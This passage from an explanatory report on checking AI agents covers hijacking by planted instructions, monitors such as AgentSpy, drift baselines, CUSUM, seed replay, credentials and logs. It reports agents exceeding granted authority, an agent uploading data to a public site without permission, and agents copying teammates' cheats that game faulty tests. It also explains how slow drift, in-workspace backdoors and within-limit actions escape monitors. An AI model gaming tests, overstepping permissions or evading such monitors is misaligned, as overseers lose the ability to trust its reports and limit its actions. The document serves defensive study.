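The first row assumes that the classifier is equally accurate for all six models and spreads its mistakes evenly among them. The second and third rows use thresholds that wrongly match fewer than 10% of pairs from different agents, which is why so many genuine pairs fail to match.

In the last row, p can be any probability. If the agent writes, types and pauses the same way no matter whose instructions it follows, each style result is equally likely with or without a hijacking. If intruders have hijacked one session in 1,000, then one in 1,000 of the sessions the style check flags will be hijacked, and so will one in 1,000 of the sessions it passes.

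Making the agent more consistent doesn't help the check detect hijacking, because the weakness doesn't depend on how unpredictable the agent is. A very steady agent that fails the check in one honest session in 100,000 also fails it in one hijacked session in 100,000. Collecting more messages doesn't help either, because multiplying any number of ratios of 1 still gives 1.

In practice the ratio may not be exactly 1. An intruder might dictate the words of a message, so that it is in the intruder's style. The new task might also require longer replies or different commands, and the earlier experiments show that tasks and instructions can both change an agent's behaviour a great deal. But honest users also give agents new tasks, and if the check has to accept all of them, a change of task is weak evidence of an intruder.

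It becomes stronger evidence when the checker knows what the user asked for. Let a be the agent's actions and s its style. The full likelihood ratio is the product of two parts:

[P(a if hijacked) ÷ P(a if not)] × [P(s given a, if hijacked) ÷ P(s given a, if not)]

The second part is close to 1, because an agent doing the same thing will do it in much the same style whether or not it has been hijacked. The first part can be large. In the earlier supercomputer example, a poisoned log file led an agent to read another project's files while investigating a failed job. Suppose agents with that task do this in half of hijacked sessions but in only one honest session in 1,000. The ratio is then 500. If one session in 1,000 is hijacked, about a third of the sessions with this action will be hijacked, compared with one in 1,000 of the sessions flagged for style.

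### Monitoring actions with AgentSpy

*AgentSpy* describes a monitoring system that runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine and records system calls. These are the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file, start another program or connect to a host. Recording them is useful because an agent's own log may show only that it ran a script. In one example, a script sends the user's private keys to an outside server and then performs the check the user expected. The agent's log shows one successful command, but the system calls show the script opening a key and connecting to the server.

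AgentSpy doesn't compare these calls with the agent's usual behaviour. It raises an alert when a call breaks one of four kinds of rule, which cover:

- reading passwords, keys and other secrets
- changing or deleting files outside the agent's workspace
- running programs from untrusted places or gaining extra privileges
- connecting to hosts that aren't on an approved list

Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on a coding agent with five attacks, one each for stealing data, destroying data, disrupting the service, installing malware and creating a backdoor. Each attack came in a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that the agent consults for a certain kind of task. The researchers ran every task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it.

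The agent carried out the malicious instruction in 18 of the 25 runs that contained it, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those 18. It raised no alerts in the other seven runs or in the 25 without the instruction. Neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate is precise enough to predict performance elsewhere. With no false alarms in 32 runs, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%. Even a rate of 1% would produce far more false alarms than correct alerts if hijackings were as rare as in the earlier example of 10,000 sessions.

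AgentSpy caught 14 of the 18 successful attacks, but that result depends heavily on which attacks the researchers chose. It caught every successful attack of the first four types and missed all four backdoors. The backdoor changed a setting in the project's version-control software so that the agent might later send code to the attacker. The change was inside the workspace, where the agent had permission to write, and involved no network connection, so it broke no rule. A rule against this change would catch it, but some legitimate tasks require the same change.

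Such rules can work even when an agent is unpredictable. In the same research, with a different model, repeated runs of one task had a similarity of only 0.60, so any narrow profile of normal behaviour would have rejected many of them. But formatting a document or checking a list of references never requires reading a private key. The operator can therefore list a few actions that no legitimate run would include, instead of describing every legitimate way to do the task.

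Rules that flag everything unrelated to the task would do much worse, because an unusual action is strong evidence of a hijacking only if agents that haven't been hijacked rarely take it. Two of the researchers examined 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent was not attacked and passed every test in all three runs. In 16 of them, the agent did something unrelated to its task in at least one run, most often contacting a website that nobody had asked it to use.

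A checker can also inspect what the agent has read. *AgentWatcher* (2026) defines detection as deciding, at each step, whether the outside material the agent has retrieved contains malicious instructions, given the user's task and the agent's reasoning and actions so far. In the supercomputer example, the detector would look for the instruction in the log file. An alert doesn't mean that the agent has been hijacked, because agents sometimes ignore such instructions, as the coding agent did in seven of the 25 runs.

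### What style would have shown in two real cases

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a cyberattack in which the intruder used an AI agent. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified the model as DeepSeek and the harness as Hermes Agent. It relied on session logs and configuration files that the attacker had accidentally exposed, not on the agent's style. The agent belonged to the attacker and wasn't posing as anyone else's, but the case raises the question of what a victim could have learned from its behaviour alone.

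Pasquini and colleagues tried to answer that question with decoy services. One asks the visiting agent to record the change it is making before it can obtain what look like valuable credentials. The service may also ask which model the agent uses. The researchers identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time by combining the agents' answers with their writing style. In a separate experiment, they identified the right harness out of four 92% of the time from how it carried out commands. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the answers became unreliable, but the writing style still helped.

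So a victim with such a decoy might have worked out that the attacker was using DeepSeek and Hermes Agent, if both were among the candidates. That would not have identified the attacker, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and anyone can run them. It also would not have distinguished the attacker's agent from an honest company's agent with the same model and harness.

The second case involved no intruder. In September 2026, OpenAI began to disclose incidents in which its own agents had misbehaved. *AgentSpy* describes one in which an agent had already found the correct data on the computer it was using, but uploaded the data to a public website without permission just so that it could cite a web address as its source. A rule against connecting to unapproved hosts would probably have flagged the upload. An investigator who saw the alert might well have suspected a hijacking, since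 an agent following planted instructions could have made the same connection. Checking the agent's style would not have shown whether it had been hijacked, because the genuine agent would have made the connection in either case.

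## Agents whose behaviour drifts

A company's purchasing agent may drift between January and June. A style check that compares its June output with samples its operator collected in January may then reject the output, even though the agent is genuine. That is a false rejection if the check is meant to confirm who produced the output, but it may be correct if the check is meant to confirm that the agent still behaves as it did when somebody approved it. In that case, the operator has to find out what changed and whether it matters.

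### Why an agent's behaviour changes

Suppose the purchasing agent starts sending most orders to a new supplier. It may have adapted legitimately because the old supplier raised its prices. The company may have announced an update, such as a new purchasing policy. The model's provider may have changed the model without telling anyone. Or the change may be harmful, for example if the agent saved a false conclusion about the old supplier in its memory and keeps relying on it. These explanations can overlap, since an update can also do harm.

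An announced update is the easiest change to handle. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for financial institutions, recommends suspending an agent whenever its provider releases a new version of the model. The operator then discards the old baseline (the record of normal behaviour used for comparison) and builds a new one before the agent returns to work.

An operator can look for unannounced changes by keeping a frozen copy of the agent as it was when approved and giving both versions some of the same live tasks. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) suggests this, among other methods. If only the working agent has changed, its accumulated memory is a likely cause. But an operator who uses the model through an API may be unable to freeze it. If the provider changes the model, both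 versions change together, and the operator can detect this only by comparing the frozen copy's new answers with its earlier ones.

Legitimate and harmful changes in an agent's behaviour can look identical from outside. Richard and colleagues describe a military planning system that reorders its priorities, either because it has received new intelligence or because it has misunderstood the commander's intent. The new order is the same in both cases, so the operator has to check what the system read and how it used that information. The researchers reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that measures of goal drift are still at an early stage and that regression testing, which repeats old tests after a software release, offers no method for setting a new baseline when behaviour changes without a release.

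### Fixed and updating baselines

An operator who keeps an agent's January samples as a fixed baseline will get more false alarms after every lasting legitimate change in its behaviour. Suppose each session gets one normally distributed score, and an alarm goes off when the score is more than 3 SD from the baseline. An unchanged agent triggers an alarm about once in 370 sessions. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, a shift of 1 SD raises the rate to once in 44 sessions, and a shift of 3 SD raises it to once in 2. If the shift is legitimate, these are all false alarms, and they continue until the operator replaces the baseline.

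An updating baseline reduces this problem by following the agent. Suppose it moves by 5% of the gap after each session:

new baseline = old baseline + 0.05 × (session score − old baseline)

After a single legitimate shift, the gap halves about every 14 sessions, so the extra false alarms fade away. But the baseline also absorbs slow change. If the agent moves by d in every session, the gap grows until the baseline is moving equally fast:

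0.05 × gap = d, so gap = 20d

If the alarm is set at 3 SD, a steady drift of less than 0.15 SD per session never produces an average gap large enough to trigger it. Yet at just under that rate, the agent moves almost 15 SD in 100 sessions.

Individual scores still vary around the average, so an agent drifting that fast would set off the alarm in nearly half of its later sessions. A slower drift is much harder to notice. At 0.05 SD per session, the average gap settles at 1 SD. The agent moves 5 SD over 100 sessions, but the operator can expect only about two alarms in that time, and isolated alarms are easy to dismiss.

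A more variable agent can change further in absolute terms before anyone notices. If the score is the length of a report and its SD is 20 words, the limit of 0.15 SD is three words per session, or 300 words over 100 sessions. With an SD of 60 words, the limit is nine words per session, or 900 over the same 100 sessions.

Rolling averages have the same weakness. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems that detects slow decline by comparing the average quality scores of the last seven and 30 days, and gives a warning when they differ by one point. During a steady decline, the seven-day average is about 3.5 days behind the current score and the 30-day average about 15 days behind, so the gap equals 11.5 days of decline. A fall of 0.085 points a day would stay just below the warning level. It would add up to 2.55 points in a month, while a sudden drop of 2.5 points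 would trigger a critical alert. The monitor also tracks how often individual results raise alerts, which might reveal the decline sooner.

People can control the updates instead. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a system that checks for drift by comparing prompts with stored examples. Users mark each alert as right or wrong, and prompts from false alarms become new examples of normal use. The system tests the old and new sets of examples before adopting any change. A user who wrongly dismisses alerts could still cause the system to miss a real problem, and its thresholds are based on only 100 synthetic prompts.

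*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a test of how much a stale baseline matters. Researchers increased an agent's randomness, then used a monitor to tell its failed runs from its successful ones. The monitor scored 0.818 on the original agent (0.5 would be chance). On the changed agent, it scored 0.793 with the old baseline and 0.814 with a new one. The old baseline did worse, as expected, but the difference is small and comes from 150 runs.

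In *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025), switching from fixed to adaptive thresholds reduced false alarms from 4.5% to below 1% and the average time to detect goal drift from 12.3 seconds to 5.6. These results provide little evidence about slower drift, such as a change that takes 100 sessions.

### Adding up small deviations

An operator can catch slow change by keeping the old baseline and adding up small deviations from it. This is a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM:

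Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

yₜ is the distance of session t's score above the fixed baseline, in SDs. The allowance k is usually half the shift the operator wants to detect quickly. The alarm goes off when the sum C exceeds a threshold h, and a second sum does the same for scores below the baseline. With k = 0.5, three sessions at 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 SD add 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, or 1.7 in total. None of these sessions is close to 3 SD, but a longer run of them will take the sum past a threshold of 5.

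The textbook chapter gives the average number of sessions before an alarm, with k = 0.5 and h = 5:

| Lasting shift in the agent | Alarm at 3 SD | Cumulative-sum test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 SD | 155 | 38 |
| 1 SD | 44 | 10 |
| 2 SD | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 SD | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative-sum test detects small shifts much sooner and raises fewer false alarms. If we ignore chance variation, the sum for an agent drifting by 0.05 SD per session passes 5 after about 24 sessions, when the agent has moved only 1.2 SD.

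However, the test also reacts sooner to harmless changes. An agent whose behaviour has legitimately shifted by half an SD will set it off about every 38 sessions, compared with every 155 for the simpler alarm, until the operator accepts a new baseline. Errors in the baseline have the same effect. A baseline averaged from only four sessions is typically off by about half an SD, so an agent that never changed may set off frequent alarms. Monitoring many features also increases the number of false alarms. If each of 20 independent features produces one false alarm every 465 sessions, the operator will get one about every 23 sessions.

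The test also works only if the change lasts. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, tried it on a classifier that keeps learning as it works. A sudden change in the data raises the classifier's error rate, but the classifier soon adapts, and the error rate may return to normal before the sum reaches the threshold. At one threshold, the test missed 8% of changes that initially raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points, but 96% of those that raised it by 50, because the classifier adapted faster to larger changes. A much lower threshold caught most changes but produced far too many false alarms on noisy data. An agent that misbehaves for a few sessions and then returns to normal could go undetected in a similar way.

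### Measuring an agent's normal range

All these methods need a reliable estimate of how much an unchanged agent varies. Richard and colleagues recommend running the agent many times on the same task, with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory, and recording its reasoning steps and tool calls. The operator can then treat the variation between these runs as normal for that task. Mehta found that agents vary more on some tasks than on others, so each task needs its own range.

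Narayanan and Nagaraj propose at least 500 runs for the riskiest agents, 200 for a middle group and 50 for the rest. Software turns the written reasoning from each run into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists is the baseline, which they call the Golden Path. The monitor compares it with the average of the agent's latest 100 runs:

drift = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two averages

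The threshold has to allow for the size of both samples. The monitor compares 500 baseline runs with a sample of 100, so if the agent hasn't changed, the expected squared distance between the two averages is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012. Splitting the baseline runs in half and comparing the halves underestimates this distance, because 1/250 + 1/250 is only 0.008. In a simulation, a threshold set this way flagged about 90% of unchanged agents in the riskiest group, when the target was 5%. Drawing random samples of the correct sizes fixed the problem.

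Narayanan and Nagaraj also distinguish two kinds of alarm. If the drift is up to 1.5 times the threshold, a person reviews some of the agent's recent reasoning while the agent keeps working. If the drift is larger, or the first kind of alarm lasts too long, the system takes the agent offline. This makes false alarms less disruptive, since most lead only to a review.

Repeated runs show how an agent usually behaves, but its usual behaviour may not be acceptable. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents exceeded the authority users had given them. Each model's rate varied little across four rounds of testing, with a standard deviation below 0.02. Tasks that led to at least one violation did so in about 83% to 86% of their runs on average. A normal range built from those runs would include the violations. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore require people to check at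 least 10% of the reasoning in a baseline before the operator relies on it.

### Stable outputs and changing reasons

An agent's reasons can also change while its outputs stay the same. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that consistently approves 73% of credit applications. If it switches from relying on applicants' income to relying on how confidently they write, its approval rate might stay at 73%, and a monitor that tracks only that rate would miss the change. Applicants, however, could learn to exploit the new rule.

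This is why they monitor the agent's written reasoning, though they acknowledge that it doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Their method is also untested on real agents. The simulation used artificial lists of numbers for 17 imaginary agents, and the monitor flagged all seven that the researchers had altered and none of the other ten. The alterations were large, so the test provides little evidence that the monitor can detect gradual drift.

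Other proposals are only frameworks. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) describes a "Mindprint", a versioned profile of an agent that includes its susceptibility to suggestion and its stability across contexts. Richard and colleagues assess other people's methods but do not test their own recommendations on a military agent.

Real models can also get worse while their answers look steady. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested three older models in 100-turn conversations that required tracking things such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not get harder. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated answers to the same turn rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A monitor that looked for erratic answers would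 have missed the decline, because a model that has lost track of the stock can give the same wrong figure every time.

The decline began so early that there was no healthy period to use as a baseline. Şenol therefore also tested conversations in which the model received a correct summary of the current state at each turn instead of the full history. This prevented the early collapse, so the monitors only had to detect planned increases in difficulty. A cumulative-sum test on accuracy detected these within 33 turns in six of 18 conversations with one model and in one of 18 with another. That version of the test could not raise an alarm before turn 40, which partly explains the poor result.

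Combining conversations should help a monitor detect smaller drops in accuracy. In Şenol's simulations, a monitor with one conversation could reliably detect only a drop of about 50 percentage points. With six conversations it could detect a drop of 20 points, and with 18 a drop of 10.

### When drift begins

People who discuss drift often assume that it builds up gradually. In Rath's simulation, agents showed detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, and the drift then accelerated. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites another simulation in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000. These figures are so far apart that they probably depend mostly on each simulation's assumptions, and an operator can't use either to decide how often to check a real agent.

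*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in real coding sessions. The researchers copied the state of long sessions at several points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. Another model then rated each reply from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like a standard AI assistant. For comparison, the researchers asked the same question after meaningless text of the same length.

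In one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real conversation than after the meaningless text. Across 57 sessions, the change was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and shrank slightly afterwards. It persisted when the software summarised the conversation to save space. The baseline therefore needs samples from long sessions too, as in Tian's tests of long conversations.

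The size of the change is uncertain. The average change across the 57 sessions was 0.165 points in the main judge's ratings, but it was indistinguishable from zero when the researchers combined the ratings of two judges. In a later test of newer models, the change ranged from 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 to almost none for GPT-6.

### Learning to cheat from teammates

An agent can also change suddenly because of what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code specially to pass a test and required agents to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code specially to pass the faulty test.

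When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' code and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. There was no intruder, and the model's weights did not change.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats also cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. In networks of 256 agents with no labels on the code, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached 12% after three further rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

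The habit lasted longest within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty team record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Starting a new conversation may therefore remove most of the effect, at least if the new agent can't see the old code.

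Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

An operator who measured success by the share of code that passed the tests would have seen results improve as cheating spread. Even one who counted cheats could miss them if the baseline kept updating. Suppose the baseline starts at a 7% cheating rate and moves 5% of the way towards each new result, with a cheat counted as 100% and an honest submission as 0%. The first cheat is 3.6 standard deviations above the baseline, enough to trigger an alarm set at 3, but it also raises the baseline to 11.65%. If the next submission is also a cheat, it is only about 2.8 standard deviations above the new baseline and triggers no alarm. With the baseline fixed at 7%, the operator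 would expect one or two cheats in every 20 submissions and would easily notice the 19 or so that a 94% rate would produce.

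## Evidence that does not rely on a predictable source

An unpredictable source is easier to check when the checker knows what caused the variation or can choose a test on which the genuine source gives a known result. Signatures, credentials and records of actions avoid the problem because they don't depend on how the source usually writes.

### Replaying a model's random choices

A checker can't look up a colleague's mood, but a computer can reproduce the randomness in a language model's output. Software calculates "random" numbers from a starting number, called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check which model wrote a text.

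To draw a token at temperature T, much of the popular software adds random noise gᵢ to the score of each token i and picks the token with the largest total:

total for token i = scoreᵢ + T × gᵢ

The noise follows a distribution that makes the model pick each token with exactly its assigned probability. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the only likely tokens are "the", with a score of 2.0, and "a", with 1.5. Someone who doesn't know the seed expects "the" 62% of the time and "a" 38%, so neither would be surprising. But if the seed gives noise of 0.3 for "the" and 1.2 for "a", the totals are 2.3 and 2.7, and the genuine model should write "a".

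The check has five steps:

1. The customer sends a prompt and a seed, and the provider returns a reply.
2. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model on the prompt and the whole reply, which gives the scores at every position in one pass. The copy always reads the provider's actual text, so one different token doesn't spoil the comparison of later ones.
3. The verifier recreates the noise from the seed and works out which token the copy would have picked at each position.
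4. At each position, the verifier subtracts the returned token's total from the total of the copy's pick. The gap is zero if the tokens match. In the example, a reply with "the" would have a gap of 0.4. The verifier caps very large gaps so that a few of them don't dominate the result.
5. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on honest runs.

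Rounding still causes small differences between computers, but more than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. The rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives. The model's replies vary as much as before from one seed to the next, but the verifier no longer has to accept all of them.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with public weights. Within 300 tokens, it distinguished 4-bit versions from the originals with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even when counting only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms. Smaller changes took more tokens to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 when a provider stored the model's working memory of the conversation at 8-bit precision.

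A slightly altered model usually picks the same token as the original, so a short reply may not be enough to detect the change. If 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched and 95% of an altered model's did, the verifier would expect 20 mismatches in 1,000 tokens from the honest provider and 50 from the altered model. That difference is clear, but in a 50-token reply the verifier would expect one mismatch from the honest provider and two or three from the altered model.

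Knowing the seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler test measures only how unlikely the tokens are, on average, under the genuine model. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the altered model's temperature until this average matched, and the simpler test then did little better than guessing. The same adjustment did not defeat DiFR, because the provider still had to return the particular tokens that the seed required.

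DiFR still has some difficulty when there are several legitimate ways of behaving. For the largest of the three models, accepting several types of hardware as honest made it hard to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Matching the verifier's hardware and software to the provider's solved this. One widely used program differed so much from the others that the researchers left it out of the honest group. A customer who considers that program acceptable would need a looser threshold.

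### What a replay proves

The verifier needs the model's weights, the seed, the settings and the code that picks tokens. Customers can't use DiFR on a model with secret weights, but the model's owner can use it to check its own servers. At temperature zero the verifier doesn't need the seed, because the software adds no noise, but a dishonest provider could use the genuine model only for those requests. The researchers haven't tested DiFR on speculative decoding, a common way to save time in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

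A match shows that the reply fits the claimed model, settings and input, but not who sent the input or whether it included an intruder's instructions. If a poisoned log file hijacks an agent, every token can still match when the verifier replays the session with the same file.

Karvonen and colleagues also describe a method that compares compressed samples of the model's internal calculations. It doesn't need the seed, and it detected a 4-bit version of the model from only two tokens. But the provider has to supply the samples, and a dishonest provider could write any text, run the genuine model over it, and send the matching samples. These would show that the genuine model had processed the text, but not that it had generated it.

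### Prompts where two answers are almost tied

A customer who has neither the weights nor the seed can still choose prompts that are especially sensitive to changes in the model. For these prompts, which Chauvin and colleagues call border inputs, the two or more most likely next tokens are almost tied.

The customer sends the prompts at a very low temperature to magnify small changes in token scores. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and a small update to the model raises one of them by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.5%, a change that would take a very large number of samples to detect. At 0.01, it rises from 50% to 88%.

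The signal-to-noise ratio described earlier has a simple formula:

ratio² = (variance of the changes in the tokens' scores) ÷ T²

The variance weights each token by its probability. When two tokens are tied and the gap between them changes by d, the ratio is d/(2T), so halving the temperature doubles the ratio. When one token is clearly the most likely, the variance shrinks much faster than T² as the temperature falls, and the ratio falls towards zero.

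Exact ties between a model's most likely next tokens should be very rare, but rounding creates many of them. To find prompts that produce ties, Chauvin and colleagues sent very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. They recorded 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference. A later check needs only three answers per prompt, because a changed model often returns the same token every time.

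Using several prompts also limits false alarms. An unchanged model that picks between two equally likely tokens gives three identical answers to a prompt a quarter of the time, but it does so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

In tests on nine small models that the researchers had altered by varying amounts, the method scored 0.9 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Model Equality Testing scored 0.61 at the same cost, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year. The new method still scored 0.87 when the only alteration was one extra training step on a single example.

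Chauvin and colleagues also tried it on commercial services and found border inputs for 78% of 131 endpoints. Before that search, they had started checking 53 endpoints from a separate list every day, and they continued for 23 days. Eight showed a lasting change. One provider's public log confirmed that it had replaced the model at one of those eight endpoints. The other seven may have changed for harmless reasons, such as new hardware.

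This method can detect that something has changed since the reference answers were collected, but it can't identify what changed. If the provider had used a cheaper model from the first day, the reference answers would also come from that model, and the check would detect no change.

### Agreed questions and call-backs

People can also choose a test with a predictable result. The colleague who writes from the shared mailbox may be terse one day and chatty the next, but can agree on a secret word with the recipient and give it when asked.

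Suppose the colleague remembers the word 95% of the time and an impostor has one chance in 10,000 of guessing it. Whatever the colleague's tone, the colleague is then 9,500 times as likely as the impostor to give the right answer, and the impostor is about 20 times as likely as the colleague to give a wrong one.

An intruder must not be able to answer the question by searching the mailbox or the web. An answer sent through the mailbox is no longer secret, so the colleague and the recipient need a new secret word each time.

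The recipient could instead call the colleague, using a number from the staff directory because an impostor could have supplied any number in the message. The recipient should ask about the particular request ("Did you ask for this client's file?"), since reaching the colleague doesn't show that the colleague made it. Even a truthful yes doesn't prove that the request is safe, because someone may have deceived the colleague into making it.

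### Credentials for agents

A digital signature lets a sender show that they hold a private key without revealing it. The sender signs a message with the key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Changing even one character of the message makes the signature invalid. To stop an impostor from reusing an old signature, the recipient can ask the sender to sign a new random number each time.

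A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed that exact message, but not who did. Many agents lack even this protection. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that ordinary API keys and bearer tokens (digital passes that work for whoever holds them) don't prove identity. People often leave them unprotected in settings files and logs, where a thief could find them and use them to place orders as a company's purchasing agent.

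NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. If an agent uses an employee's login instead, nobody can later tell which of them placed an order. Credentials should expire quickly and allow only what the task requires. Software can also require the sender of each token to prove possession of a private key, so that a copied token is useless by itself.

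The standards are still developing. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, says that the draft by Booth and colleagues received more than 600 formal responses, but the project to demonstrate its ideas was still only planned in November. The draft leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later work. A company that issues credentials to its own agents will therefore get help sooner than an online shop that wants to know whose agent is visiting.

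### Why a hijacked agent still has valid credentials

An intruder who hijacks an agent doesn't need to steal its key, because the agent follows the planted instructions and signs the resulting order itself, as it would any other. The signature therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, as an unchanged style does.

Credentials can still limit the damage. In the supercomputer example, a credential that covered only project A would have stopped the agent from reading project B's files. But if an intruder tells a purchasing agent to buy useless goods from an approved supplier, within the agent's spending limit, the order will pass the credential check.

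Narrow permissions are also harder to write for an unpredictable agent. Booth and colleagues ask how an operator can set the minimum permissions when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". An operator who allows every action the agent might need also gives an intruder more room to act, much as a loose threshold does in a style check. Asking a person to approve each unusual action is only a partial solution, because NIST points out that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

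### Records of actions

A log can show what an agent did with its permissions. In *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, Kotz describes two industry groups that want investigators to be able to use logs to reconstruct events and distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did.

Logs can also help expose an impostor. If the supplier's records include an order that doesn't appear in the purchasing agent's log, another program may have placed it. To help expose a hijacking, the log needs to include what the agent read as well as what it did. Booth and colleagues propose tracking where prompts and other inputs came from, which could let an investigator trace a strange order back to an instruction in an email.

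The agent shouldn't be able to edit its own log. A common protection is to give each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that if someone changes an old entry, the next entry's code no longer matches. This shows whether anyone has altered the log, but not whether the entries were complete or true when the software wrote them. A record made by the operating system, like the one AgentSpy uses, can include actions that the agent's own log leaves out.

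Somebody has to interpret even an accurate log. Enterprise Security Tech reports on security guidance that describes hijacked agents approving payments and changing contracts while their audit logs look legitimate. Such payments are within the agent's permissions, so an investigator can recognise them as wrong only by comparing them with what the user asked for.

### Combining provenance with behaviour

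In October 2026, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, proposed combining several of these kinds of evidence. Their system, called ABCD, records four things about an agent:

- a hash (a short code calculated from a file) of its model's weights, with the model's version and settings
- its behaviour over time, such as how quickly it responds and how often it refuses requests
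- its public key and identifier
- its owner, and what the owner has authorised it to do and for how long

Checking both a message's signature and the sender's response speed makes sense because one check can fail while the other still works. For example, a thief who steals the key can sign messages but may run a different model that responds at a different speed.

However, nobody has tested the system on real agents. Ramil and colleagues provide mathematical proofs that depend heavily on their assumptions. The proof that an impostor can't pass as the agent assumes that the impostor doesn't have the agent's private key. The proof that the system detects a replaced model assumes that the replacement changes some measured behaviour by more than the permitted amount. The researchers acknowledge that an intruder can escape detection by staying within every limit.

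The hash records which weights the owner registered, but the owner keeps those weights private, so a verifier can't recalculate the hash to confirm that the agent still uses them. Detecting a replaced model therefore depends on a behavioural check, which is less sensitive when the agent's normal behaviour varies more. In the researchers' example, a trading agent's response time is normally 200 milliseconds, with an SD of 15, and the check allows a deviation of up to three SDs, or 45 milliseconds. A reading of 280 milliseconds raises an alarm. If the SD were 30, the limit would be 90 milliseconds and the same reading would pass.

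Ramil and colleagues consider six threats, but none is an agent following planted instructions. A hijacked agent would still have the registered model, a valid key and its owner's authorisation, so it would pass all four parts unless the instructions changed its measured behaviour or made it exceed its permissions.

One of their other ideas could help with a hijacking, provided something else detected it. In the example, any trade above $10,000 waits about 13 minutes before going through. The owner sees an alarm, withdraws the agent's authority, and stops a $50,000 trade that was waiting.

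### The costs of making an agent uniform

An operator could also try to make the agent predictable, for instance by setting its temperature to zero, giving it fixed message templates, or requiring it to take the same steps every time. This would reduce false alarms in a style check, but an impostor could easily copy a fixed template.

Less variation can also hide small changes to the model, and a very regular agent may reveal more about itself. Ramil and colleagues point out that publishing an agent's behaviour could help competitors work out its strategy, and that a consistent response time might show how complex its model is.

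Requiring an agent to be predictable can also interfere with its work. A purchasing agent that always follows the same steps can't switch suppliers when prices rise or find another way to order when a website fails. Making its calculations exactly repeatable can tie the operator to one type of hardware and one version of the software.

Recording the seed avoids many of these drawbacks, because the agent can keep varying its answers while a verifier with the right access can still check them. The operator can use credentials and logs for anything the verifier can't check by replay.

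### Which evidence detects which problem

The table assumes that the operator has good reference samples and that nobody has tampered with the log. "Model test" covers DiFR, border inputs, and the audits that compare only text.

| Evidence | Impersonated agent | Hijacked agent | Drifted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style check | Can detect a different model or different instructions, but not an exact copy | No help if the style stays the same | Can detect a change in style, but not its cause |
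| Model test | Can detect a different model, but not the same model run by someone else | No help, because the model is still genuine | Can detect a changed model, but not a false conclusion saved in memory |
| Credential | Stops anyone without the key, but not someone who has stolen it | Remains valid, but narrow permissions can limit the damage | Remains valid, but narrow permissions can limit the damage |
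| Action log | Can reveal orders that the genuine agent never placed | Can show forbidden actions and, if it includes inputs, the planted instructions | Can show how the agent's actions have changed over months |
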